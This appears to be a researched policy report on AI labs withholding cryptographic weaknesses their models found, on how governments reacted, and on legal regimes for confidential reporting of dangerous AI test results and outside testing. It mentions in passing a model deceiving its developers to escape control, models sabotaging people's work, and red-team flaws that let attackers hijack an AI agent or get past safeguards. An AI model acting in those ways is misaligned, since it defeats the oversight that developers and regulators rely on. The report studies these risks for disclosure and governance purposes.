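The next morning, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claim about the broken standard, according to Reuters and *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026). The companies that could have confirmed or denied the rumour stayed silent.

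### The lattice papers

Later on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. An unreleased version of its model Claude had found the results. One paper describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards, and the other three support the security of lattice methods. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported that the attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

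The review group's promised statement was about these papers. Its members wrote that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards. On 1 December the Science Media Center in Germany published *Gerüchte um Verschlüsselung*, in which Müller-Quade, Jager and colleagues (2026) also saw no immediate danger. The centre wrote in its summary that the speculation of the preceding days was probably exaggerated.

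Anthropic had two sets of results, one it was about to publish and one it meant to withhold. When the first came out, it seemed to explain all the rumours. That conclusion was reasonable, but it lasted one day. Aaronson had distinguished between the two sets, and wrote on 30 November that he still could not rule out the more alarming stories.

The mix-up mattered because the lattice papers are about the cryptography that people are supposed to adopt, while the sealed findings are about the cryptography they already use. Someone who thought the government's warning referred to the lattice papers might have put off switching, which is the opposite of what the government wanted.

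### Two notices on 2 December

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised the owners of national security systems, the US government's most sensitive networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that this, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing, presents a significant threat".

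On the same day, the NSA issued a second statement with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

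Both claims can be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. In its sentence, the NSA grouped the discoveries with quantum computers, which it had been warning about for years. It was also addressing people whose information may have to stay secret for decades. An attack that becomes practical in ten years is a problem for them now because, as the NSA noted, adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

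The joint statement is worded more loosely than it seems, though. A threat that is not "immediate and widespread" could still be immediate for a few targets. Nobody defined "immediate", so a reader could take it to mean weeks or years. National security systems also already faced a deadline on 1 January, as Otto (2026) mentions in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Readers needed to know this because it may explain some of the urgency.

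Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's call that night. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

### What officials and the companies confirmed

The first clear confirmation came from Britain. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The discovery concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able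 to exploit the discovery, and said people should not worry about their bank accounts.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported the same day that unreleased AI models had found the weaknesses. The companies confirmed this in their joint statement on 5 December. They also said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, which ended the confusion that began with the NSA's notice. By 6 December, the public record was as follows.

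| | Confirmed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | When they found them, and whether they found the same ones |
| What is affected | Some cryptography in current use, but not the US post-quantum standards | Which algorithms |
| Severity | No immediate threat to the public, in the judgement of the companies and the British agency | What an attack would take, and how soon anyone could carry one out |
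| Handling | The companies told the US government, restricted access and are withholding their methods | Who has access, and what would end the secrecy |

Kaminsky said which day he would explain the flaw he had found, but Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date or condition for releasing their findings. They wrote that they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", so a decision to release the findings would probably involve officials too.

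### Reasons to believe the warning

Outsiders can't examine the findings, but they can look at who vouches for them and what those people have at stake.

Whitehouse's confirmation is useful because it came from a different government, but it may not be independent. The British agency heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse is not reported to have said whether his own mathematicians had checked it. The support of eight companies is weaker evidence, because most of them already wanted customers to switch to post-quantum cryptography. However, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, one of the others, wrote that officials or companies had briefed his firm and that it was "a big deal".

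Anthropic and OpenAI's decisions about their own systems are more persuasive. They had planned to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. A company could easily bluff about a discovery in a press release, but it would be unlikely to rebuild its own security in a hurry to support the bluff.

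This evidence suggests that the weaknesses are real. It is much weaker evidence of how bad they are, since a cautious company might respond quickly even to a weakness that attackers could not use for a decade. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent. That is the natural reading, but it relies on the companies' own assessment.

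### How people responded

The warning prompted some organisations to act. On 3 December, NIST, the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, told organisations to speed up "aggressively" and promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods than the 2035 deadline in its draft. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, recommended a fast and consistent switch to quantum-safe cryptography the same day, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026).

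The NCSC called for urgent action but kept Britain's existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said some people had wrongly treated the deadlines as optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and people with up-to-date devices from reputable suppliers will get the rest automatically. Britain and the two companies presumably knew of the same discoveries, but they chose dates more than three years apart. A small company deciding how much to spend next year would have had trouble knowing which example to follow.

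Investors had to guess as well. Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on 1 December, the day before the notices, and had fallen to about $43,300 by 5 December. When the companies published their statement, the price rose to nearly $44,700 within three minutes, then dropped back to about $43,200 by mid-afternoon. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply during the week.

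Other news may have moved these prices too. But the companies had not said whether the discoveries affected the cryptography that Bitcoin uses, so their reassurance told Bitcoin owners little about whether their holdings were safe. In March, Google's team had published a proof with its warning, partly to avoid this kind of alarm.

By the weekend officials were trying to calm people. "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food," one told Caputo and colleagues. The White House and the companies coordinated their statements on 5 December, after seeing the effect of two differently worded agency notices published on one day. Experts had been giving similar advice since 3 December. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found that they agreed there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that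 businesses should still switch quickly.

### Trusting the gatekeepers

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), Christopher Soghoian, who works on privacy and security, made the fullest case against the government's handling of the findings. He complained that everyone outside a small circle had to rely on "breadcrumbs" that might be wrong. As he understood it, the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and would lose access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. Academic cryptographers, who would normally explain such a discovery to the public, had mostly said nothing about it.

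Soghoian's practical concern was that frightened organisations would change their systems too fast. They had years to plan and test fixes for the year 2000 date bug. Replacing cryptography in a hurry would cost more and could knock out important services.

Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept them to itself so it could read other people's messages. There is no public evidence that it had, though GCHQ's silence about public-key cryptography shows how long such an agency can keep a mathematical discovery secret. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it finds, but Soghoian doubted that this process covers attacks on the underlying mathematics. He wanted people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

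The concern is greater abroad. Xinhua asked how other countries could be sure that AI would strengthen everyone's security and not secretly help one state read the rest of the world's messages. Britain received the details from a close ally, but countries without such an ally may have had only the press releases.

The argument for secrecy is that if the companies published their methods now, anyone able to follow them could attack systems that had not yet switched to new cryptography. Most organisations can't make that switch as quickly as an internet provider could install Kaminsky's patch. The companies wrote that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

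Goldwasser's point is a good reason to look for weaknesses but a weaker reason to hide them. As The Rupture Brief noted, an adversary who can make the discovery alone does not need the companies to publish it. Secrecy mainly holds back those who could use a method but not discover it. In cryptography, that is probably a large group that includes many governments.

The case for withholding the methods therefore seems strong, but the case for withholding the names of the algorithms is weaker. Organisations that knew the names could fix the affected systems first, and people who relied on something else could stop worrying. But every attacker would also learn where to look, before most defenders could respond. That danger shrinks as outsiders publish their own guesses. Soghoian listed several that had appeared within two days of the notices. If one of them is right, attackers who believe it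 already know where to look, while cautious organisations are still waiting for official word.

As a middle option, the review group urged AI companies to tell cryptographers which attacks they had tried, which systems had withstood them, and how much computing power and effort they had spent on each. Defenders would then have evidence that the replacement systems were sound. However, a reader could notice which well-known systems were missing from the list and suspect that those had been broken. The companies could avoid this by reporting only on the post-quantum standards, which everyone is supposed to adopt anyway.

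### How long two discoverers can keep a secret

Two companies found weaknesses separately, within what they describe as recent months. If they found the same ones, that is a bad sign for secrecy. Suppose every capable laboratory that searches has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset any chance from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance that the next laboratory succeeds is:

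*P* = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

With two successes in two attempts, *P* is 75%. But laboratories seldom announce failed searches, and if two others had tried and failed, *P* would be 50%. The two companies may also be more like each other than like anyone else, since their researchers read the same papers and train similar models. Two cases can't support a precise figure, and the old rediscovery rates for software flaws don't help much with mathematics. Still, the estimate suggests that a third discovery would not be surprising.

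If the companies found different weaknesses, each weakness has only one known discoverer and may stay secret longer. But that would also mean that two companies found at least two weaknesses, within a short time, in cryptography that experts had trusted. Another laboratory might find a third that nobody has reported to a government.

To try to slow this down, the companies have tightened security around their most capable models and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those measures don't bind anybody else, and the companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." The NCSC's blog post *Cryptographic agility* likewise advises organisations to plan for cryptography that changes faster than they are used to.

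The warning will probably shorten the time the finding stays secret, because researchers now know there is something to find. Kaminsky's details stayed secret for 13 days after his warning, and Google's circuits for 63. The two companies need about 200 days from their statement to finish switching by the end of June 2027. Organisations that follow the British timetable have more than 1,480 days for their highest-priority systems alone.

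Some of these withheld findings are harder to work out than others. Dullien was an expert looking at a flaw that could be explained in a page, and Schrottenloher could start from Google's earlier papers. In the 2026 case, someone who correctly guessed which algorithm was weak would still have to work out how to attack it, which mathematicians had failed to do before the companies had their models. The method could stay secret much longer than the algorithm's name, at least until other people have equally capable models.

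Switching to new cryptography in time will protect an organisation's new messages, but not old ones that an adversary has already copied. If the weaknesses turn out to expose those copied messages, the method would have to stay secret for as long as their contents mattered.

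## Confidential reports of AI test results

Anthropic and OpenAI privately told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses their models had found, and officials then warned the public in December 2026. Since 2024, researchers have proposed making such private reports routine so that governments can prepare for an AI model's dangerous ability before attackers learn of it. California and the European Union now require AI developers to report some of what they know about their models' dangers, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. But in California and New York, a dangerous test result does not by itself require a developer to tell the authorities quickly.

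### What a test produces

Suppose the diary company worries that a chatbot could teach people to open its locks. It hires testers, who write ten questions about the lock, ask the chatbot each one and save the conversations. A locksmith then judges the answers. Each part of the record could help a thief in a different way.

| Output | In the diary test | What a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Seven of the ten answers are right | That this chatbot is worth stealing or tricking |
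| Test questions | Ten questions about the lock | Which steps experts consider difficult |
| Transcripts | The chatbot's full answers | The method, wherever the answers are right |
| Expert judgements | A note that only the fourth step is wrong | Which part of a failed method to fix |
| Test set-up | The wording and extra tools that got the best answers | How to get the same help |

The score is usually the least revealing part of a test result. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, cites a benchmark on which leading models outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Readers learn that the models know a great deal about viruses, but they see none of the answers. Hersman cautions that the benchmark measures knowledge, and that building a weapon takes more than knowledge. Publishing the questions can also ruin a test, because developers may train their next models on them, even by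 accident.

Some tests are legally risky to finish. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who gets a model to produce nuclear secrets might break American law just by receiving them. Proving that a model can design an illegal drug could require making the drug.

O'Brien and colleagues reason that defenders have time to prepare as long as attackers either don't know about an ability or can't get hold of a model that has it. Publishing the test score of an unreleased, well-guarded model therefore does little harm, but if anyone can download the model, defenders are protected only as long as attackers don't know about the ability.

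### Who would report, and when

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and produced the most complete plan for handling such results. They call abilities "dual-use" if they pose a serious risk to security or public safety, and some of these abilities could also help defenders. The people who discover them, called finders, could be independent researchers or work for the developer, a testing firm or a government. Under the plan, finders would report to a central US government office, which would pass the important reports to the agencies and companies able to respond.

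Congress would require the leading developers to report dangerous abilities. Others who find them could report voluntarily, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. Developers would also give independent researchers a clear way to report these abilities to them, as many software companies do for security flaws.

What would trigger a report is less clear. The plan starts from the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covers models that make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or can evade human control. Many of the experts considered such definitions too vague. Companies might report everything for fear of penalties, or very little for fear of legal trouble.

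O'Brien and colleagues note that even simple labels could cause confusion, since one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another 1,000 or more. They therefore want government and industry to agree on categories, modelled on a system that sorts software flaws by how urgently they need action.

Each report would fully describe the dangerous-capability tests and their results, along with the developer's safety measures and the computing power behind the model. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training techniques, mainly to protect trade secrets that thieves could use to build a competing model. The test results could still contain a working method for causing harm, and the plan does not yet specify how much detail to include.

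The omissions could also prevent officials from repeating a result. In one of the plan's invented scenarios, researchers bring out a biology tool's dangerous ability partly by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected data), but fine-tuning techniques are on the list of things to leave out.

### From the central office to the agencies

The office would sort the reports by type of danger and send each one to a working group for that type. The Energy Department might lead on nuclear weapons, for example, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on cyberattacks. Each group would verify the result and plan a response with companies and outside experts. If hundreds or thousands of people might die, the matter would go to the president and the National Security Council. For some dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers, no agency is clearly responsible,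 so the central office might have to handle those itself.

O'Brien and colleagues expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year and estimated that an office of 15 people would cost about $8 million a year. They thought most reports would come from five to ten companies that test their models roughly every three months. If each company filed a separate report for each of the plan's six kinds of danger after every round of tests, these companies would file 120 to 240 reports a year. With 1,000 reports a year, each staff member would have to handle about 67, or more than one a week.

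That estimate dates from before AI models began sending software maintainers more security reports than they could handle. An office that accepts reports from the public could face the same problem. The plan suggests giving trusted finders an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. This would help the office but might leave an unknown researcher waiting.

### What the plan borrows from software disclosure

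The plan follows the same order as software disclosure: a finder tells the people who can respond, and the public learns later. Unlike software disclosure, it sets no deadline for publishing the finding, so a government could keep it secret indefinitely. O'Brien and colleagues do want time limits for developers to send their reports, and mention a US law that gives companies 72 hours to report serious cyber incidents.

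A fixed date would be harder to choose than it is for a software flaw. A company can patch a flaw, but restricting one model does not stop somebody else from building another with the same ability. In the plan's cyber scenario, a developer discovers during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. It tells the government, and together they use the model to find and fix weaknesses. A hostile country builds a similar model a year later, and its attacks achieve little. The defenders have to finish before the rival model is ready, and they don't know in advance when that will be.

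A rule for releasing confidential findings could still help. The agency could review each one for release when a comparable model becomes public, since secrecy protects much less by then.

### The Federation of American Scientists version

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) is a shorter version of the plan, written as a proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. It proposes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the central office because the bureau already received test results under Biden's order. It also warns that the next administration might overturn this reporting requirement, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

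The fallback proposal was a set of voluntary agreements. An agency could promise in writing to keep a developer's reports confidential and not to use them in competition cases. If the government created no central office, a research organisation such as Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, could take its place. Voluntary agreements need no new law, but a developer could decline to sign one.

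### A threat fusion centre

In June 2026 the US government took much stronger action without any such system. Anthropic had judged its model Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability, and had given selected defenders access through its Project Glasswing programme. On 12 June the government forced the company to withdraw both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Anthropic objected that officials had reacted to a narrow method of bypassing the safeguards. It restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

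Hersman, who once ran the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, blames the confusion partly on the lack of a standard process and shared facts. Hersman proposes a permanent AI threat fusion centre, where developers and intelligence agencies would exchange secrets. Developers would share test results, worrying prompts and outputs, and signs of misuse. The agencies would explain what hostile groups were trying to do, so that developers could test for the right dangers. The centre would start with biology.

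Because of secrecy rules, the centre would depend on a small group of US citizens with security clearances, and would prepare less secret versions of its findings for everyone else. It would also lower the secrecy level of material on a schedule, which is closer to a release rule than anything in the 2024 plan.

The centre would also need changes to the law. Export controls restrict the sharing of information about weapons, so a developer may risk prosecution by passing on a dangerous finding but not by keeping quiet. Export controls also made it difficult to share the bird flu papers with approved scientists.

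Hersman wants a guarantee that officials won't use the shared information to punish developers. After the events of June, a company might well fear losing a product if it reported frankly. But too broad a guarantee could leave officials unable to act against a developer they know is reckless. A narrower one could prevent officials from punishing a developer for reporting a danger, while still letting them act if the developer does nothing about it.

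A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told agencies to build partnerships with AI companies within 120 days. Hersman thought the memorandum focused too much on cyber threats and still treated the partnerships as ad hoc. No general federal duty to report dangerous test results appears to have replaced the one Trump revoked.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Most of its reporting rules apply to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish its methods for managing catastrophic risk and, when it releases a new model, summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

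The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require it to send the full version to the state, so the finding stays with the developer, which can destroy the record after five years.

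Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. This rule matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or may never release it.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act's redaction rule matches California's. Public.Law's copy of the rule, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, still listed a start date of 1 January 2027 when the site checked it in October. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended the act, the confidential summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.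 Developers need the office's agreement to use a different schedule. The office can also write further rules, and it charges the large developers for its costs.

### Model reports to the EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models create. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet these duties, and the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it. Signatories must send the EU AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide by the law firm BCLP.

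The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test the models itself, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
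| What it receives on test results | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The same | Model Report on risks and safety measures |
| Deadline for test results | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Every three months, or an agreed schedule | Before the model goes on the market |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
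| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; staff see reports on internal use only if they need to | Exempt from public-records requests; only authorised staff see reports on internal use | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

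For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. That is 600 times California's maximum for one violation, so the European rules give a large company much more reason to file an accurate report.

### Dangerous results that trigger no prompt report

California's 15-day reporting deadline applies to "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York uses the same definition.

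If a developer discovers in testing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the discovery does not count as an incident. The state might learn of the result in the next quarterly summary, if the developer has assessed the risk of using the model internally. Otherwise, the result might first appear, in summary form, when the developer releases the model. Under the plan by O'Brien and colleagues, the discovery itself would trigger a report.

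The cryptographic weaknesses appear to fall outside California's rules. The law counts expert help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk no matter who uses it, but counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack on a bank by people using a weakness that a model had found would not meet that definition. Anthropic and OpenAI told the federal government about the weaknesses anyway, but another developer could have not reported them without breaking this law.

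The European rules also leave a gap. A developer must file the Model Report before putting a model on the market, so a company that keeps its most capable model in-house may never have to file one for it.

### Reports between developers

A rival developer may need a warning more urgently than a government does, because its own model may have the same dangerous capability. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found that developers rarely shared test results, because they feared leaking trade secrets and didn't know whether competition law allowed sharing them.

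In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in advanced AI. The Forum does not appear to have published a count of these exchanges, or an example of one member warning another about a dangerous test result. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the agreement works for such results.

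The agreement also doesn't bind developers outside the Forum, whose models may have the same abilities. Hersman suggests that a government centre could collect reports from many companies and remove the companies' names before sharing what it learned. This would also ease the concern about competition law.

### Whether the recipient can act

The federal government could use the cryptographic findings because it employs many cryptographers. A report on a virus or a deceptive AI model would need different experts, and the two state agencies don't obviously have them. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly coordinates responses to disasters such as fires and earthquakes, and New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers.

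California's law requires its agency to review incident reports and allows it to pass them to the federal government, but doesn't expressly provide for either step with the quarterly summaries. A summary that revealed a serious danger could therefore stay in the agency's files and never reach the federal experts who would understand it. New York's law expressly allows its agency to send the summaries to other government bodies.

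The EU AI Office has the strongest powers because it can test a model itself and compare the results with the developer's report. It may lack the staff to do this often. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

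Defenders may also need to use the model. A hospital that learns an AI can find flaws in its software still has to find those flaws, and the quickest way may be to run the same AI. In an essay for Aspen Digital, four Comcast employees objected to developers alone deciding who gets early access. They fear that whole sectors could miss out, and want public rules on who qualifies. Comcast could benefit from such rules, but their concern is valid because a confidential report doesn't help an organisation that can neither read it nor use the model.

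### Whether reports stay confidential

California and New York exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risk from public-records requests. New York's exemption still applies to a report after the office sends it to another government body.

New York's bill exempts assessments "pursuant to" section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422, so whether the exemption covers them may be disputed. A court would probably decide that it does, since section 1421 requires developers to have methods for making the assessments. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by changing the section number in the exemption.

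Federal law offers less certain protection. O'Brien and colleagues would rely on the exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. That exemption suits a developer's training methods, but it may not cover an independent researcher's discovery that a model can help make a weapon. A new federal law could exempt dangerous findings, as the state laws do.

In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act protects the confidentiality of information that companies give to regulators. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that the article also requires officials to protect this information with adequate cybersecurity. People can request documents from the Commission, which can refuse on public security grounds.

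These exemptions protect the reports from disclosure requests but not from theft. Like a collection of unpatched software flaws, the reports could attract spies, so an agency has good reason to hold the conclusions and leave most transcripts with the developers. Inspectors could read the transcripts there when they needed to check a conclusion.

### Whether outsiders can tell that a developer reported

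The public can see that a California developer has published its risk methods and model summaries, and where it made redactions, but cannot see the confidential filings. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, combining the details so that nobody can identify the companies. That report need not mention the quarterly summaries, so a developer could skip one without the public noticing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

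New York will publish a list of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. But the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, so a company could appear on the list without having sent a risk summary. New York's first yearly report on incidents isn't due until January 2028.

The redactions are also hard to check, because no official automatically sees the original. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year. The verifier would read the unredacted documents, judge whether the redactions were lawful and publish a summary.

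A simpler remedy for the quarterly summaries would be to publish the dates on which each developer filed. Every large developer that assesses internal risks has to file on a regular schedule, whether or not it has found anything alarming, so the dates would reveal nothing about the contents. A similar list for incidents would be riskier, because even one entry would reveal that something had gone wrong.

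## Outside testers who publish conclusions and keep the details

The public seldom learns what officials think of the confidential reports that the law requires AI developers to file. Some developers also let an outside tester examine their evidence and publish a judgement. Readers then hear from someone other than the company, although they still can't see the evidence.

Suppose the diary company claims that nobody can open its new lock in under an hour. It invites a locksmith into its workshop to study the drawings and try her tools on the lock. She then publishes one sentence agreeing with the company. A thief learns almost nothing from it. How much a customer learns depends on who paid the locksmith, which drawings she saw, and whether the company could have stopped her from disagreeing publicly.

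### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used this arrangement for decades. In a blinded drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who a placebo. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, isn't supposed to know either, because it could use early results to change the trial in its product's favour. But someone has to check those results during the trial, in case the drug is killing people.

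In some drug trials, an independent statistician shows the unblinded results to a monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug. The board normally tells the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

Repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when the drug does nothing. If a board checked the results five times and stopped the trial whenever they passed the usual 5% test, the risk would rise to about 14%. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that is very strict at first and relaxes as the data accumulate. The board calculates *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much such differences vary by chance. With *K* equally spaced checks, the board recommends stopping at check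 *k* if *z*, in either direction, exceeds:

*z*~k~ = *C* × √(*K* ÷ *k*)

For five checks and an overall risk of 5%, *C* is 2.04.

| Check | Share of the data collected | Stop if *z* exceeds | Chance of this at that check if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 1 in 800 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1 in 120 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 in 24 |

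A *z* of 2.5 at the third check would look convincing on its own, but the board would say "continue", and the sponsor would not learn how close the trial had come to stopping.

Boards set boundaries for harm as well. In 2002 the board for a trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 American women recommended stopping it about three years early because breast cancer cases had crossed the boundary and the overall risks appeared to exceed the benefits. The researchers published the results within two months. Boards can depart from a boundary, but everyone knows in advance roughly what would lead a board to recommend stopping a trial.

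AI developers also set thresholds, but theirs are harder to apply. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risk that AI might automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two groups of experts who saw much of the same evidence could disagree about whether the models had crossed it, whereas a monitoring board can calculate whether *z* is above 2.63.

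### Nuclear tests that the developer can't read in full

An AI company can't easily test whether its model reveals nuclear weapons secrets. Its staff generally lack the classified knowledge to recognise a correct answer, and under the born-secret rule they might break the law by keeping one. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists questioned Anthropic's models and judged the answers against what they knew.

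Anthropic described the exchange in the documentation for its 2025 models. NNSA withheld its detailed findings from the company to protect nuclear information, and shared only "high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic used these to design safeguards and did not publish the results.

One publicly reported product of this work was a program that automatically sorts conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic built it using a list from NNSA of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one, such as a student's questions about reactors. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the program had caught about 95% of the worrying conversations in a small test on invented examples, with no false alarms. The result did not show how much nuclear knowledge the model behind it contained.

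NNSA has the right expertise and does not sell AI models, so its opinion would carry weight. But the public has only Anthropic's account of the tests. NNSA could say whether a model had stayed below a limit agreed in advance. Even that would give spies some idea of which models were worth stealing, which may be why NNSA hasn't done it.

### Government institutes in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for several developers, often before release. They give each developer detailed results so it can fix problems. The public usually gets a summary from the tester or the developer.

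In 2025 the American centre found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day, before the public heard about them. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI announced roughly how many there were but did not publish the prompts that had worked.

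The institutes sometimes publish scores themselves. In April 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The score helped outsiders judge whether Anthropic was exaggerating the model's hacking ability, without revealing how to carry out the attack.

Developers have more control when they write the summary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model. It said it reports their findings in the documents that accompany its models "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

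The American centre said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It has published only a fraction of these. Some of its fullest reports are about Chinese models that anyone can download, which it can test without the developer's cooperation. A yearly list of completed evaluations, even without results, would show readers how many remain unpublished.

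### A published check on redactions

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic showed METR the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions.

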